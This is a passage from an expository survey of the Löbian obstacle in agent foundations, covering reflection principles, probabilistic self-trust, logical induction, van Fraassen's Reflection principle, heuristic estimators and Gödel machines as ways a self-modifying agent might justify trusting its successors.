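The conclusion requires one more inaccessible cardinal than the proof did. But if every version the system might install is safe for t updates, the original system is safe for t+1, counting the installation itself. So the original system is safe for t+1 updates if L(t+1) holds. The claim required of v has the same form, so v can approve its successors by the same argument.

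The principle works because L(t+1) implies that HOL has a model in which L(t) is true. Everything HOL proves is true in this model, so Safe(t, v) is true there. Claims about programs and updates mean the same inside the model as outside, so Safe(t, v) is also true outside it. The model can be different for each t, which is roughly where the name comes from. The variable t ranges over models of a single theory, HOL, so the designers don't need a variable over theories.

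Unlike κ, t has a definite meaning, but using it requires the designers to assume L(t) for every t. That assumption follows if a Mahlo cardinal, a much larger kind of infinite size, exists. Set theorists often assume that one does, but ZFC can't prove it if ZFC is consistent. Safe(t, v) also covers only t updates at a time, so the method is suited to protecting a file but not to making sure that someone eventually presses a button.

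Fallenstein and Kumar wrote about 1,800 lines of code to generate the reflection principles automatically, and about 1,000 lines of supporting proofs. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Fallenstein worked, reports difficulties that earlier theoretical work had not revealed. The most important came from HOL's polymorphism, which lets one theorem cover many types of object. The reflection principle has to treat each type separately, and can't cover the type that serves as its universe of sets.

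The grant-maker Open Philanthropy asked twelve anonymous reviewers to assess this paper and two others from MIRI. Nate Soares (2016), who worked at MIRI, quotes their assessments and responds to them in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews*. An external reviewer noted that the paper includes no worked example of a self-updating program, and that HOL still seemed to lack a runnable checker for proofs written inside it. Soares agreed, and said that work on a follow-up project was going slowly because HOL needed changes.

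Two of Open Philanthropy's advisers doubted the underlying problem matters in practice. One thought an agent would probably avoid it by judging its own reliability by the kinds of evidence people use. The other expected real agents to rely mainly on heuristics, and suggested that an agent could add enough reflection axioms for any finite number of generations.

This last suggestion seems right as engineering advice. An agent that starts with a million rounds of reflection could have a million generations of successors before the rounds ran out, and almost all of them could prove that the pump will shut off. Soares replied that MIRI had no plans to run agents of this kind. He saw the obstacle as a symptom of a gap in the theory of good reasoning, and thought that choosing a large number would hide the gap without filling it. He also argued that a heuristic is unlikely to work well if it approximates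 a method that would fail.

A theorem prover can also approve its replacement without reflection. Milawa accepts a new proof checker if given a proof that the old checker could already prove every sentence the new one can. The requirement concerns only provability, so Milawa never has to infer that a sentence is true because it is provable. Fallenstein and Kumar hoped to build a version of HOL that would instead require a proof of soundness. This would allow stronger successors, which Milawa's requirement excludes.

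Amin argues for self-modifying software whose changes carry proofs, partly because of progress in verification and large language models. If those proofs are allowed to justify changes to the proof checker itself, designers will have to choose between a requirement like Milawa's and some form of reflection.

### From proof to expected utility

Demski and colleagues study agents that choose the action with the highest expected utility, the average value of its possible outcomes weighted by how likely the agent thinks each one is. Such an agent doesn't need to prove that a successor will achieve the goal. In their terms, one decision-maker trusts another if, given the chance, it would not prefer to modify the other. The two can be the same agent at different times, or a person and an AI system.

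Their agents follow updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. UDT recommends the action that the agent would have wanted to commit to before making any observations. In one version, UDT 1.1, the agent chooses a policy that specifies an action for every possible observation.

For UDT 1.1, Demski and colleagues assume only that a policy's value depends on its outward behaviour. Suppose an agent considers a policy in which it rewires itself to press a button tomorrow. A policy in which it only pretends to rewire itself, and then presses the button anyway, has the same outward behaviour, so it is just as good. The agent therefore never strictly prefers to modify itself. But it has already chosen all its actions, so it doesn't have to trust any future reasoning.

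In UDT 1.0, the agent chooses each action separately, without knowing what it will choose in other situations. This can give it a reason to modify itself. Suppose someone asks an agent to press a red or a green button, erases its memory of the choice, tells it that this is the second time, and asks again. The agent gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it expects its other choice to be red, it does better by pressing red now. It would have earned more if it had rewritten itself to press green both times.

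Any theorem about UDT 1.0 therefore has to rule out such cases. Demski and colleagues first prove one by assuming that if a complete policy is at least as good as the agent's own, so is each of its actions taken separately. They find this unsatisfying because it assumes that the agent trusts itself, without explaining how the agent's way of deciding could justify that trust.

Their main theorem uses more specific assumptions. Suppose an agent considers modifying itself so that it will take the action a in some later situation. The proof compares this with leaving itself alone:

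1. Modifying itself is exactly as good as pretending to do so and then taking a anyway.
2. That is no better than taking whichever action in the later situation has the highest expected utility.
3. The agent expects its future choice to be at least as good as the best action now appears to be.
4. The agent is certain that it will choose by UDT 1.0, though it doesn't know what it will choose. So it expects at least as much from leaving itself alone as from the modification.

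Line 3 takes the place of reflection, which agents that act on proofs relied on. It amounts to assuming, without derivation, that any action the agent's procedure chooses will be as good as the best action looks now. Demski and colleagues regard this assumption as very strong, and compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is. It comes close to violating the Vingean principle that an agent should be able to trust a successor without predicting its actions. Line 4 also relies on an unstated assumption about coordination, which excludes cases like the two buttons.

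The theorem shows only that no modification is strictly better than leaving the agent as it is, so the agent could still modify itself if a modification were equally good. The theorem also covers only modifications that change a single later action and don't lead to further modifications. Demski and colleagues expect that one could relax this restriction, but not remove it for agents that learn. Such an agent never observes all the consequences of a permanent change to itself, so it can't learn from experience whether the change was a good idea.

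They describe these results as sketches. All of the results use the same probability distribution to evaluate every decision, so the agent doesn't need anything like a variable over theories, but the theorems don't cover a successor that starts from different beliefs. The proof of the main theorem also has the agent estimate what it will expect in other situations, which requires a probability distribution that can reason about itself.

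## Does confidence short of certainty avoid the problem?

Löb's theorem causes trouble for an agent that is sure of its own correctness. In *Trusting Yourself (Formally)*, Christiano asked what happens to an agent that is only 99% sure. Such an agent can safely be almost sure that a theory is consistent, but being almost sure that its own probabilities are right is much harder.

### Being 95% sure of a theory

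Suppose the machine M believes whatever it can prove in a sound theory T, and estimates probabilities for sentences it hasn't settled. M gives Con(T) a probability of 95%. T neither proves nor refutes Con(T), so this estimate doesn't conflict with anything M can prove. Löb's theorem doesn't apply, because it requires a proof of □A → A, which M doesn't have.

M can now make some use of its assistant's reports. Let A be the Π1 sentence "at every step, the controller keeps the valve closed". If T is consistent, it proves only true Π1 sentences, so M gives at most 5% to "T proves A, but A is false". Suppose M gave "T proves A" a probability of 50% before the report. At most 5 of those 50 points belong to cases where A is false, so after the report M should be at least 90% sure of A. If M gave "T proves A" only 10% beforehand, the same calculation guarantees only 50%. An inconsistent theory proves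 everything, so a surprising proof is also evidence that the theory is inconsistent.

This is a reasonable way to rely on T. But M's estimates come from some procedure other than proof in T, and M's confidence in T gives it no reason to trust that procedure.

### An agent that is sure of its calibration

Someone is well calibrated if, for example, 80% of the things they consider 80% likely turn out to be true. Christiano turned this into a belief that an agent X could have about itself. Let P be X's present probabilities. For every sentence A and every number p,

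P(A is true, and X gives A probability p) = p × P(X gives A probability p).

The phrase "X gives A probability p" refers to X's opinion at some chosen time, now or later. When p is 1, the two sides are equal, so X is certain that if it gives A probability 1, then A is true. This is local reflection with "gives probability 1" in place of "proves". Christiano thought that X could then carry out Löb's argument and become certain of A, though he wasn't sure.

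Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb prove a closely related result in *Axioms for Type-Free Subjective Probability* (2024). Their system adds a probability function Pr to a theory of numbers. Pr obeys the usual laws of probability and applies to sentences that themselves mention Pr. Once the system has proved A, a rule lets it conclude Pr(A) = 1. Adding Christiano's equation for the agent's present opinions makes the system inconsistent. The proof uses a sentence λ equivalent to "Pr(λ) < 1".

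1. Suppose "Pr(λ) = 1" has a positive probability. Given that Pr(λ) = 1, λ is false, so its conditional probability is 0. According to the equation it should be 1. So "Pr(λ) = 1" has probability 0.
2. "Pr(λ) = 1" is equivalent to "not λ", so "not λ" has probability 0 and λ has probability 1.
3. The system has now proved Pr(λ) = 1. By the rule, "Pr(λ) = 1" has probability 1, which contradicts line 1.

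Christiano's 99% version allows the ratio of the two probabilities in his equation to be anything from p − 0.01 to p + 0.01. This tolerance doesn't block the proof, because in line 1 the ratio is 0 and the equation requires 1.

He also suggested that an agent might escape by never giving anything probability 1, but this isn't enough. X also has to be unsure of the exact values of its own probabilities. Suppose X's probability for the sentence "my probability for this sentence is below one half" is a, and X is 99% sure that it is a. If a is below one half, X is at least 99% sure that the sentence is true, so a is at least 0.99, a contradiction. If a is one half or more, X is at least 99% sure that the sentence is false, so a is at most 0.01, also a contradiction.

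Gödel's theorem sets another limit. Cieśliński and colleagues show that no consistent extension of their system proves that all its own theorems have probability 1. By the laws of probability, 0=1 has probability 0, so such an extension would prove that it doesn't prove 0=1, which a consistent extension can't do. Weaver's system W proves that all its theorems are assertible, but it avoids this problem because it can't prove that 0=1 isn't assertible.

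They leave open whether a consistent system could prove the weaker claim that any sentence has probability 1 conditional on the system proving it. Such a system would prove that its own consistency has probability 1. This wouldn't violate Gödel's theorem, since the system has no rule for inferring a sentence from its having probability 1.

### Knowing one's probabilities approximately

MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) announced a result by Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász. Although a language can't contain its own truth predicate, it can contain a symbol for its own probability function, as long as the function's information about its own values is only approximate.

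They require the function P to be coherent. This means that P behaves as if someone chose a model of T at random, with P(A) as the chance that A is true in the chosen model. Every theorem of T then has probability 1. Ideally, P would also satisfy

a < P(A) < b if and only if P( a < P(⌜A⌝) < b ) = 1

for every sentence A and all fractions a and b. The sentence λ rules this out, as *Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”* explains. The 2013 result keeps one direction:

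If a < P(A) < b, then P( a < P(⌜A⌝) < b ) = 1.

For example, if P(A) is 0.7, the agent is certain that its probability for A lies between 0.69 and 0.71, and also between 0.6999 and 0.7001. It doesn't have to be certain that the value is exactly 0.7.

Now let G be equivalent to "P(⌜G⌝) < 1/2".

- If P(G) were below one half, the agent would be certain of this, and so certain of G. P(G) would then be 1.
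- If P(G) were above one half, the agent would be certain of this, and so certain that G is false. P(G) would then be 0.
- So P(G) is exactly one half. The agent is certain that the value is extremely close to one half, but it gives only a 50% chance to the value being below one half.

The difference is smaller than any ordinary positive fraction. Some of the models that could be randomly chosen contain numbers larger than every ordinary number, and the reciprocals of those numbers are that small.

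To show that a suitable P exists, we start with any coherent assignment Q that gives T's theorems probability 1. We then consider all such assignments that give probability 1 to every correct finite-precision statement of Q's values. If Q is one of them, it meets this condition for its own values, so we can take P to be Q.

For the single sentence G, we can draw this as a graph, with Q(G) on the horizontal axis and the permitted values of P(G) on the vertical axis. The only permitted value is 1 when Q(G) is below one half and 0 when it is above. At exactly one half, every value from 0 to 1 is permitted, because knowing Q(G) approximately doesn't settle whether G is true. The graph is a step with its vertical side filled in, so it crosses the diagonal, where P(G) = Q(G), at one half. If the agent had to know Q(G) exactly, only 0 would be permitted at one half, and the diagonal would pass through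 the gap without meeting the graph.

Kakutani's fixed-point theorem extends this to all sentences at once. It requires that at least one assignment is always permitted, that any mixture of permitted assignments is also permitted, and that the graph has no gaps of this kind.

### What the 2013 result doesn't provide

Yudkowsky noted in *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* that the proof gives no way to compute P. In fact, no program can compute it. Suppose a program could estimate P(A) to within 0.1 for every sentence A. By the recursion theorem, we can write a program q that obtains the estimate for "q outputs 1", then outputs 0 if the estimate is above one half and 1 otherwise. T can verify q's output by calculation, so P("q outputs 1") is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second. Either way, the estimate is wrong by at least one half.

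The agent also can't be certain that it satisfies the principle, as the sentence λ, which is equivalent to "P(⌜λ⌝) < 1", shows. If P(λ) were below 1, the agent would be certain of this, and so certain of λ, which would make P(λ) equal to 1. So P(λ) is 1, and the agent is certain that its probability for λ is below 1, a belief that is false by an infinitely small amount. If it were also certain that its probabilities are coherent and satisfy the principle, it could derive a contradiction: "My probability for λ is below 1, so I am certain of this, so I am certain of λ, and my probability for λ is 1." Agents that use Fallenstein's theory T_κ have a similar false expectation about κ.

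The principle may not determine what the agent believes, either. Let H be equivalent to "P(⌜H⌝) > 1/2". The graph for H steps up instead of down and crosses the diagonal at 0, 1/2 and 1, so the principle allows the agent to assign H any of these probabilities. By contrast, Löb's theorem settles Henkin's sentence, the counterpart of H for provability. *Meditations on Löb's theorem and probabilistic logic* describes an attempt to find a probabilistic version of Löb's theorem that would deal with sentences like H.

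A commenter on Yudkowsky's post found a problem for agents that use P to make decisions. Let G be equivalent to "P(⌜G⌝) < 0.1", so that P(G) is 0.1. Action A pays $10 if G is false and nothing if G is true, while action B pays $5. A seems to be worth $9. But suppose the agent is certain that it will choose B. The principle doesn't constrain its beliefs conditional on choosing A, so it may believe that G would probably be true in that case. B then looks better, so the agent chooses B, as it was certain it would.

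Yudkowsky wrote that the Löbian obstacle would remain until someone had specified a computable version of the principle and shown how a self-modifying agent would use it. One reason is that the principle concerns what the agent knows about its present probabilities, but an agent about to build a successor needs to know whether later probabilities will be reliable.

### Certainty about every instance

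Weaver's machine can prove that S proves each A(n), but it can't conclude "for every n, A(n)". Probability theory seems to offer a way to draw that conclusion. A common rule, countable additivity, makes the probability of "for every n, A(n)" the limit of the probabilities of "A(0) and A(1) and … and A(n)". Under this rule, anyone who is certain of each instance is also certain of the general statement.

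But this rule is too strong for an agent that can describe its own probabilities. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) considers functions that obey it in a language combining arithmetic with empirical terms. Such a function is certain about calculations, so by the rule it gives every true sentence of arithmetic probability 1. By Tarski's theorem, no arithmetical formula can define such a function.

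Cieśliński and colleagues added countable additivity to their system as an axiom. The resulting system is consistent but ω-inconsistent, which means that there is some property for which it proves, for each of the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, that the number has the property, and also proves that some number lacks it. They consider this almost as bad as an outright contradiction. An agent that can describe its own probabilities therefore has to be less sure of some general statements than of all their instances together.

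### Logical induction

*Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, describes a procedure that a computer can run, though very slowly. One program lists more and more theorems of a theory such as PA. On each day n, another program gives every sentence A a probability P_n(A), which acts as the price of a ticket that pays $1 if A is true. The prices must not let any trader with an efficient strategy make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

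The self-trust theorem compares the agent's opinion on day n with its opinion on a later day f(n). Let φ_n be a sentence that the agent considers on day n, and let p_n be a threshold such as 0.9. Then

E_n( 1(φ_n) · Ind(P_{f(n)}(φ_n) > p_n) ) ≳ p_n · E_n( Ind(P_{f(n)}(φ_n) > p_n) ).

E_n is the value the agent expects on day n, and 1(φ_n) is 1 if φ_n is true and 0 if it is false. Ind is 0 if the later probability is at or below the threshold, rises gradually from 0 to 1 in a narrow band just above it, and is 1 above that band. The sign ≳ means that any amount by which the left side falls below the right shrinks to zero as n increases.

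The inequality closely resembles Christiano's equation. The left side is roughly the probability that φ_n is true and that the agent will later be more than 90% sure of it. The right side is 0.9 times the probability that the agent will later be more than 90% sure of it. So conditional on later being more than 90% sure that the valve is safe, the agent is already at least about 90% sure that it is. It doesn't have to predict the later calculation's result. If the agent kept violating the inequality, a trader could profit by buying tickets on day n and selling them on day f(n).

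*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account of the same work, gives the related result that the agent's present probability for a sentence is approximately the average of the probabilities it expects to have later.

The agent also comes to trust its axioms to a limited extent. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, the probability the agent assigns on day n to "PA has no proof of 0=1 with f(n) or fewer symbols" approaches 1 as n grows. If PA is consistent, each of these statements is a theorem of PA, because a finite search confirms it. The agent usually has no time to run that search, but a trader who bought tickets on these statements whenever they cost less than 99 cents could eventually profit every time, so the prices have to rise.

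The agent's probability for Con(PA) itself approaches a limit strictly between 0 and 1, because a logical inductor never becomes certain of a sentence that its theory doesn't prove. The agent's trust in the bounded statements is weak evidence about whether the axioms are sound. An agent that used the unsound theory U would also become confident that U has no short contradiction, for any computable meaning of "short", even though it would become certain that U is inconsistent.

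These results all hold only eventually. One could replace the agent's probabilities for the first million days with arbitrary numbers, and the agent would still satisfy the definition. An agent that must decide on day 100 whether to build a successor can't tell from the theorem whether day 100 is late enough. This is the approach's main practical weakness, since an agent may get only one chance to make such a decision.

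### Should one trust one's later opinions?

Philosophers have debated a very similar principle since 1984, when Bas van Fraassen proposed it under the name Reflection. It has no connection with provability:

P_now( A | P_later(A) = r ) = r

In words, your probability for A now, conditional on your later giving A probability r, should be r. Dividing Christiano's equation by P(X gives A probability p) produces the same principle.

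Van Fraassen defended the Reflection principle by showing that anyone who violates it will accept a set of bets that is sure to lose money. *Distorted Reflection* (Briggs 2009) sets out these bets in general form. You would violate the principle if, for example, you thought there was a 50% chance that you would become 90% sure of A, but that even then A would be only 50% likely.

- You sell a bookmaker a ticket for 50 cents that pays $1 if A is true. The sale is cancelled unless you become 90% sure of A.
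- If you do become 90% sure, you buy an equivalent ticket for 90 cents. The two tickets cancel out, and you have lost 40 cents.
- You also bet 20 cents, at even odds, that you will become 90% sure. This reduces your loss to 20 cents if you do, and costs you 20 cents if you don't.

You therefore lose 20 cents whatever happens. Yet there are cases where violating the principle seems right. Briggs collects six kinds, including these:

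- David Christensen imagined a drug that makes people 99% sure they can fly. If you know you are about to take it, you should still think that you can't fly.
- William Talbott pointed out that you may be eating spaghetti now and know that you will forget it. Later you will give it a probability of 10%, because that is how often you eat spaghetti, but you should be sure of it now.
- In Frank Arntzenius's example, monks toss a coin to decide whether you travel to Shangri-La through the mountains or by sea. If you go by sea, they will replace your memories with memories of the mountains. You are now in the mountains and can see them, but you know that after you arrive you will be only 50% sure that you came this way.

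Briggs argues that you should follow the principle only if you are certain that you will respond to true evidence by the standard rule, conditionalisation. Under this rule, when you learn E, your new probability for A equals your old probability for A given E. If you are almost certain that you will follow this rule, you should come close to following the principle. According to Briggs, the bets exploit the bettor's doubts about their own future reasoning, and such doubts needn't be incoherent.

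This qualification is a condition that one's future self must meet to be trusted. Logical inductors meet a similar condition by design, because the self-trust theorem is about what a fixed program will compute. The theorem doesn't apply to a machine that is later damaged or altered, so an agent would need other evidence that its hardware will keep running the program.

Briggs's derivation also assumes that the agent knows its own present probabilities perfectly. That assumption includes the case of van Fraassen's principle where "later" means "now", which he considered uncontroversial. But λ shows that this case fails for an agent that assigns probabilities to sentences about its own probabilities. Cieśliński and colleagues add that if an agent follows the ordinary version of the principle and will in fact have the same probabilities tomorrow, it can't be certain today that they will be the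 same.

### Do variables over theories come back?

The principles so far concern one agent whose program stays the same. For an agent that may change its program or build a successor, we can replace the later self with a variable e that ranges over reasoners:

For every e that meets the admission condition, P( A | e gives A probability p ) = p.

An agent that can't list its successors needs this variable for the same reason as an agent that acts on proofs. Unless it relaxes the equation as logical induction does, it must also avoid admitting its own current program, because λ would otherwise produce a contradiction.

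An agent that tries to do without the general claim by dividing its belief among many theories still needs a language in which to describe them and a program that lists them. For instance, it might give 60% to one theory of its surroundings and 40% to another, then let the evidence decide, but any theory missing from the list has no probability.

Demski's post *Reflective Bayesianism* examines the assumption that the truth is on the reasoner's list of hypotheses. One could suppose that the world is a computer program, that ZFC can describe it, or only that mathematics can describe it in some way. Under the last assumption, Demski points out, no fixed set of axioms is enough, because by Tarski's theorem each set leaves out something that mathematics can describe.

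He gives an example of what can happen when none of an agent's hypotheses is true. The agent watches a fair coin but considers only two hypotheses, that heads comes up one third of the time or two thirds of the time. Each head doubles the odds in favour of the second hypothesis, and each tail halves them. After ten more heads than tails, the agent considers the second hypothesis 1,024 times as likely as the first. But with a fair coin the lead keeps changing between heads and tails, so the agent switches between the two hypotheses forever.

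The agent would do better to add "the coin is fair" to its list. Conditionalisation never adds hypotheses; it only redistributes belief among those already listed. So an agent that expects to improve its list has to trust a future self whose hypotheses it can't yet name, which means it needs the variable again.

Demski distinguishes simple belief in a method, which means reasoning by it, from reflective belief, which means accepting the claims that would justify it. An agent can follow the laws of probability without believing that its hypotheses include the truth. It might believe only that it is calibrated, but this is a weak endorsement of its method, because someone who assigns 50% probability to each digit of 010101… being 1 is perfectly calibrated despite missing the pattern.

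An agent can also rationally prefer another reasoner's probabilities to its own without knowing what they are. In Demski's example, the description of those probabilities includes running an accurate factoring program. The agent hasn't factored the numbers, but it knows that the program will. It trusts this named program because it can prove what the program does. To trust every program with the same property, it would have to quantify over programs.

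### A conjecture about heuristic arguments

Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, suggest that reasoning that is open to revision may escape Löb's theorem. They start from how mathematicians estimate things they can't prove. A number near N is prime with probability about 1/ln N. If we treat "x is prime" and "x+2 is prime" as independent, there should be about N/(ln N)² twin prime pairs below N, and so infinitely many in total. The same reasoning predicts infinitely many pairs of primes x and x+1, but we revise that estimate once we notice that one of the two numbers is always even.

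A heuristic estimator is a hypothetical program that takes a statement and a set of such arguments and estimates the statement's probability. Christiano and colleagues don't know of any program with all the properties they want.

They then ask what it would mean for an estimator to trust itself. If an estimator that trusts itself reads an argument that there exists an argument for A, this should raise its probability for A even if it hasn't found the second argument. Löb's proof needs the implication "if there is an argument for A, then A", but the estimator wouldn't have to give this implication a high probability. It would only treat the existence of an argument as a reason to believe A, which later arguments could outweigh.

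Such an estimator might even conclude that ZFC is consistent:

1. ZFC proves that for every finite set of its axioms, there is a proof in ZFC that the set is consistent.
2. The estimator treats the existence of a proof as persuasive, so it considers each finite set almost surely consistent.
3. There are only countably many finite sets, so almost surely all of them are consistent, and therefore so is ZFC.

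Weaver's machine couldn't take this step. Christiano and colleagues label the discussion as speculation, and the argument faces a serious objection. Every theory that contains PA proves that it can prove each instance of its own consistency. An estimator that treated this as strong evidence would assign every such theory a probability of consistency near 1 until it was given an argument to the contrary. It would do so whether the axioms were those of ZFC or contained an undiscovered contradiction. A good estimator would need some way to tell these cases apart.

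They also consider sentences about the estimator itself. They call an estimator sound if no arguments can permanently drive its probability for a true sentence to zero, and they know of no diagonal argument that rules out soundness in this sense. Let G be a sentence equivalent to "some set of arguments would permanently keep the estimator from approaching certainty about G". They suggest that G could be true while the estimator's probability for G settles at 1−ε, where ε is the probability it assigns to being unsound. An estimator could then be sound while remaining slightly unsure that it is.

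*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) develops the idea that an estimator shouldn't be able to predict its own errors. One of its proposed requirements, iterated estimation, resembles van Fraassen's principle but replaces the passage of time with further arguments. If an estimator predicts that more arguments will raise its estimate, it should raise the estimate now. It can be hard to tell whether an estimator meets this requirement, so the paper also considers a simpler one, that the errors should average to zero over a range of problems. It finds obstacles to meeting even the simpler requirement in two estimation problems. Nobody has yet built an estimator that could be used to test the conjecture about Löb's theorem.

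## Does an agent need to believe in its own soundness at all?

Reflection principles and calibrated probabilities both give an agent some reason to rely on conclusions it hasn't reached yet. Several people have suggested that an agent could have good grounds for keeping, copying or improving its reasoner without any belief that those conclusions are reliable.

### Predicting the outcome of each choice

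The simplest proposal is in the comments on *Trusting Yourself (Formally)*. One commenter thought the agent could just predict the results of keeping its deduction engine and of replacing it with a random device. Another added that the agent can prove the random device gives false verdicts but can't prove the engine does, so the device looks worse. Christiano replied that an agent whose deductions don't help is better off saving the energy used to run the engine, so showing that the device is bad doesn't show that the engine is worth running.

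Suppose the agent will face many choices between a box with a nickel and an empty box. The random device is free and finds the nickel half the time, so it earns an average of 2.5 cents per choice. If the engine costs 1 cent per use, it has to be right more than 70% of the time to do better. How could the agent establish that the engine is this reliable?

- It can run the engine on each choice now. But then it has already done the work it was deciding whether to do.
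- It may be able to prove that the engine's answers pass some independent check. If the task is to factor numbers, and the engine multiplies the factors together before reporting them, the agent can prove that every product will be right without knowing any of the factors. That argument is about multiplication and doesn't use the soundness of the agent's theory.
- Otherwise, it has to get from "the engine proved that the nickel is in box A" to "the nickel is in box A", which is the reflection principle in Christiano's reply.

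The agent needs reflection only when it can't compute the verdicts in advance and has no independent way to check them. If the engine is one named program, the comparison has to quantify over that program's future verdicts, but not over theories. If the agent is deciding whether to adopt engines not yet designed, the comparison has to quantify over programs too.

### Proving that a new reasoner proves the same sentences

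In 2004, Yudkowsky argued on a mailing list that a self-rewriting machine could switch to a new proof verifier only after proving "if the new verifier accepts P, then P". Wei Dai replied that this asks too much. The purpose of a new prover is speed, so the machine only has to prove that the new prover will prove a sentence if and only if the current one will. If e is an index of the current theory and e′ is an index of the new one, this is

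∀x ( Prov(e′, x) ↔ Prov(e, x) ).

The formula relates provability to provability, not to truth, so Löb's theorem doesn't rule out a proof of it. When e and e′ are the same number, the formula is a tautology. If e′ lists the same axioms in a different order, PA can usually prove the equivalence by a routine argument about the two programs.

Safety requires only that the current theory already proves everything the new one proves. The theorem prover Milawa requires this of new proof checkers. Program 31, which stops listing PA's axioms if Goldbach's conjecture fails, meets this requirement because it lists only axioms of PA. Showing the converse, that the new theory proves everything the current one proves, would in effect require a proof of Goldbach's conjecture.

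A reasoner that proves more than T fails both tests. For example, T⁺, which is T plus local reflection for T, fails because it proves Con(T), which T doesn't. Yet T⁺ is sound if T is.

In the same discussion, Ben Goertzel suggested a looser test, under which whenever the new verifier accepts P, either P is true or the old verifier would have accepted it. This test still excludes T plus the axiom Con(T), though it seems to leave room for new theorems. Since 0=1 is false, the machine would have to prove that if the larger theory proves 0=1, then so does T. The larger theory proves 0=1 exactly when T proves its own inconsistency, so this amounts to proving that if T proves its own inconsistency, then T is inconsistent. As we have seen, a sound T can't prove this.

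Even an exact copy of a machine that runs faster is not necessarily better, as Yudkowsky (2004) pointed out in *A difficulty with AI reflectivity*. If a machine's program repeatedly presses a button that gives it the equivalent of an electric shock, a copy that runs twice as fast gets shocked twice as often. To count speed as an improvement, the machine has to assume that what it is already doing works.

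Yudkowsky sketched a way around this, in which new verifiers have to pass only the one-way test and all other rewrites have to increase expected utility. But some parts of the machine, such as the connection between the verifier and everything else, would have to be permanent. He warned that he hadn't formalised the idea and that it might contain a catastrophic flaw. He was more interested in an AI that could weigh the merits of classical and intuitionistic mathematics, and neither test helps a machine decide whether to move to the stronger of the two.

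A commenter on *AI reflection problem* objected that an agent could copy its prover this way, but not the decision rule that allowed it to do so. We can see the difficulty by supposing that M follows the rule "adopt any prover that I have proved passes the one-way test". When M has such a proof, it has proved that the new prover passes and needs no further trust. But to approve the rule in advance, or to build a successor that follows it, M would have to prove

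for every e′, if T proves that e′ passes, then e′ passes.

Suppose e′ lists both 0=1 and its negation. It then proves everything, so it passes only if T is inconsistent. For this e′, the required statement is the same one that blocked Goertzel's test. M can therefore apply the rule one replacement at a time without being able to prove that the rule is safe. Each test involves only two programs, but a policy of using the test quantifies over programs, so M needs reflection again to prove the policy safe.

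### The Gödel machine

Yudkowsky and Wei Dai were discussing the Gödel machine. Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* describes it as a computer that can rewrite any part of its own software, including its proof searcher. It starts with that proof searcher and an ordinary problem solver. Its axioms describe its hardware, initial program, rewards and what it knows about its environment. It can also read part of its memory and add what it finds as a theorem.

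The searcher looks for a program, which Schmidhuber calls switchprog, together with a proof of the target theorem:

u(run switchprog now) > u(keep searching)

Here u is the machine's expected total reward over its remaining lifetime. Once the machine has a proof, it runs switchprog, which may replace everything, including the proof searcher.

The machine takes the first rewrite that it can prove is an improvement. Schmidhuber argues that this isn't short-sighted, because the option to keep searching includes every better rewrite that the machine would find later, so a switch that beats searching also beats waiting for one of those. He gives a similar answer to the worry that later rewrites might be destructive, which is that the utility of running switchprog already includes the effects of all the rewrites that follow.

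The machine doesn't need an axiom that it is sound, but its designers need to believe something about its axioms. Schmidhuber's theorem assumes that they are consistent, which isn't enough in general. Suppose they include the axioms of the unsound theory U, and the machine can choose an option that gives an enormous reward once a search finds a contradiction in PA. The machine could then choose this option and wait forever. Consistency is enough if a finite calculation from true axioms can settle every comparison of utilities, since the calculation would contradict any false target theorem.

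The proof of the target theorem must also account for later proofs. Schmidhuber suggests it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher is worthwhile. But a faster searcher will find rewrites that the old one would have missed within the machine's lifetime, and the machine will adopt them because its axioms prove that they are improvements. To prove the speedup worthwhile, the machine must show that these rewrites really will be improvements, or find an argument that doesn't depend on them.

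*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) makes this difficulty precise. The paper describes an agent with a fallback policy, such as doing nothing, and a component that suggests other actions. The agent takes a suggested action only if its theory T proves that the action is at least as good as the fallback. The agent is essentially a Gödel machine if its fallback policy uses the same procedure at later steps.

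Suppose that a suggested action would install a successor of the same design. To show that the action is at least as good as the agent's fallback, it is enough to prove three things:

1. If the successor always used its own fallback, the result would be at least as good as the agent's fallback.
2. Whatever the successor observes, it either uses its fallback or takes an action that its theory proves is at least as good.
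3. If the successor's theory proves that an action is at least as good as its fallback, then it is.

The first is a claim about the environment, and the second follows from the successor's source code. The third is the reflection principle behind the Löbian obstacle. If the successor also uses T, then T can prove the third only if T already proves that the successor's fallback is the worst possible policy.

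Refusing to trust a successor can lead to a better outcome. In the procrastination paradox, an agent that reasons in ZFC can't justify leaving the button to its successor, so it presses the button itself if that is its fallback.

A Gödel machine can also sometimes rewrite itself without trusting later proofs. A commenter on *AI reflection problem* describes a lever that delivers the maximum possible reward. The machine can prove that no other program does better than one that always pulls the lever, whatever its proof searcher might find later. But that rewrite doesn't give it a better prover. For harder problems, the commenter sees no reason to expect the search for a target theorem ever to succeed. Schmidhuber accepts that the machine has to ignore improvements it can't prove, so in the worst case it keeps its initial problem solver.

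Fallenstein and Soares also show how the agent can get by with less than full reflection. Suppose that rewards are computable and that later ones count for less, so that the total is finite. "Action a is at least as good as the fallback" is then equivalent to:

For all N and K, the reward from a over the first N steps, plus the most reward that could follow, is at least the reward from the fallback over the first K steps.

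A finite calculation can check this for any given N and K, so the whole comparison is a Π1 sentence. To rely on the successor's proof of it, the agent only has to believe that the successor's theory is consistent. T still can't prove its own consistency, but Fallenstein and Soares cite a construction of an infinite series of sound theories, each of which proves that the next one's Π1 theorems are true. An agent using one of these theories can approve a successor using the next, and so on without end. Unlike the agents in Herreshoff's series, these agents don't have to believe anything false.

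The target theorem refers to only one new program, but that program's utility depends on every program it might later switch to. The utility function therefore quantifies over programs, and if rewrites can change the machine's axioms, it also quantifies over theories.

### Holding the trust outside the language

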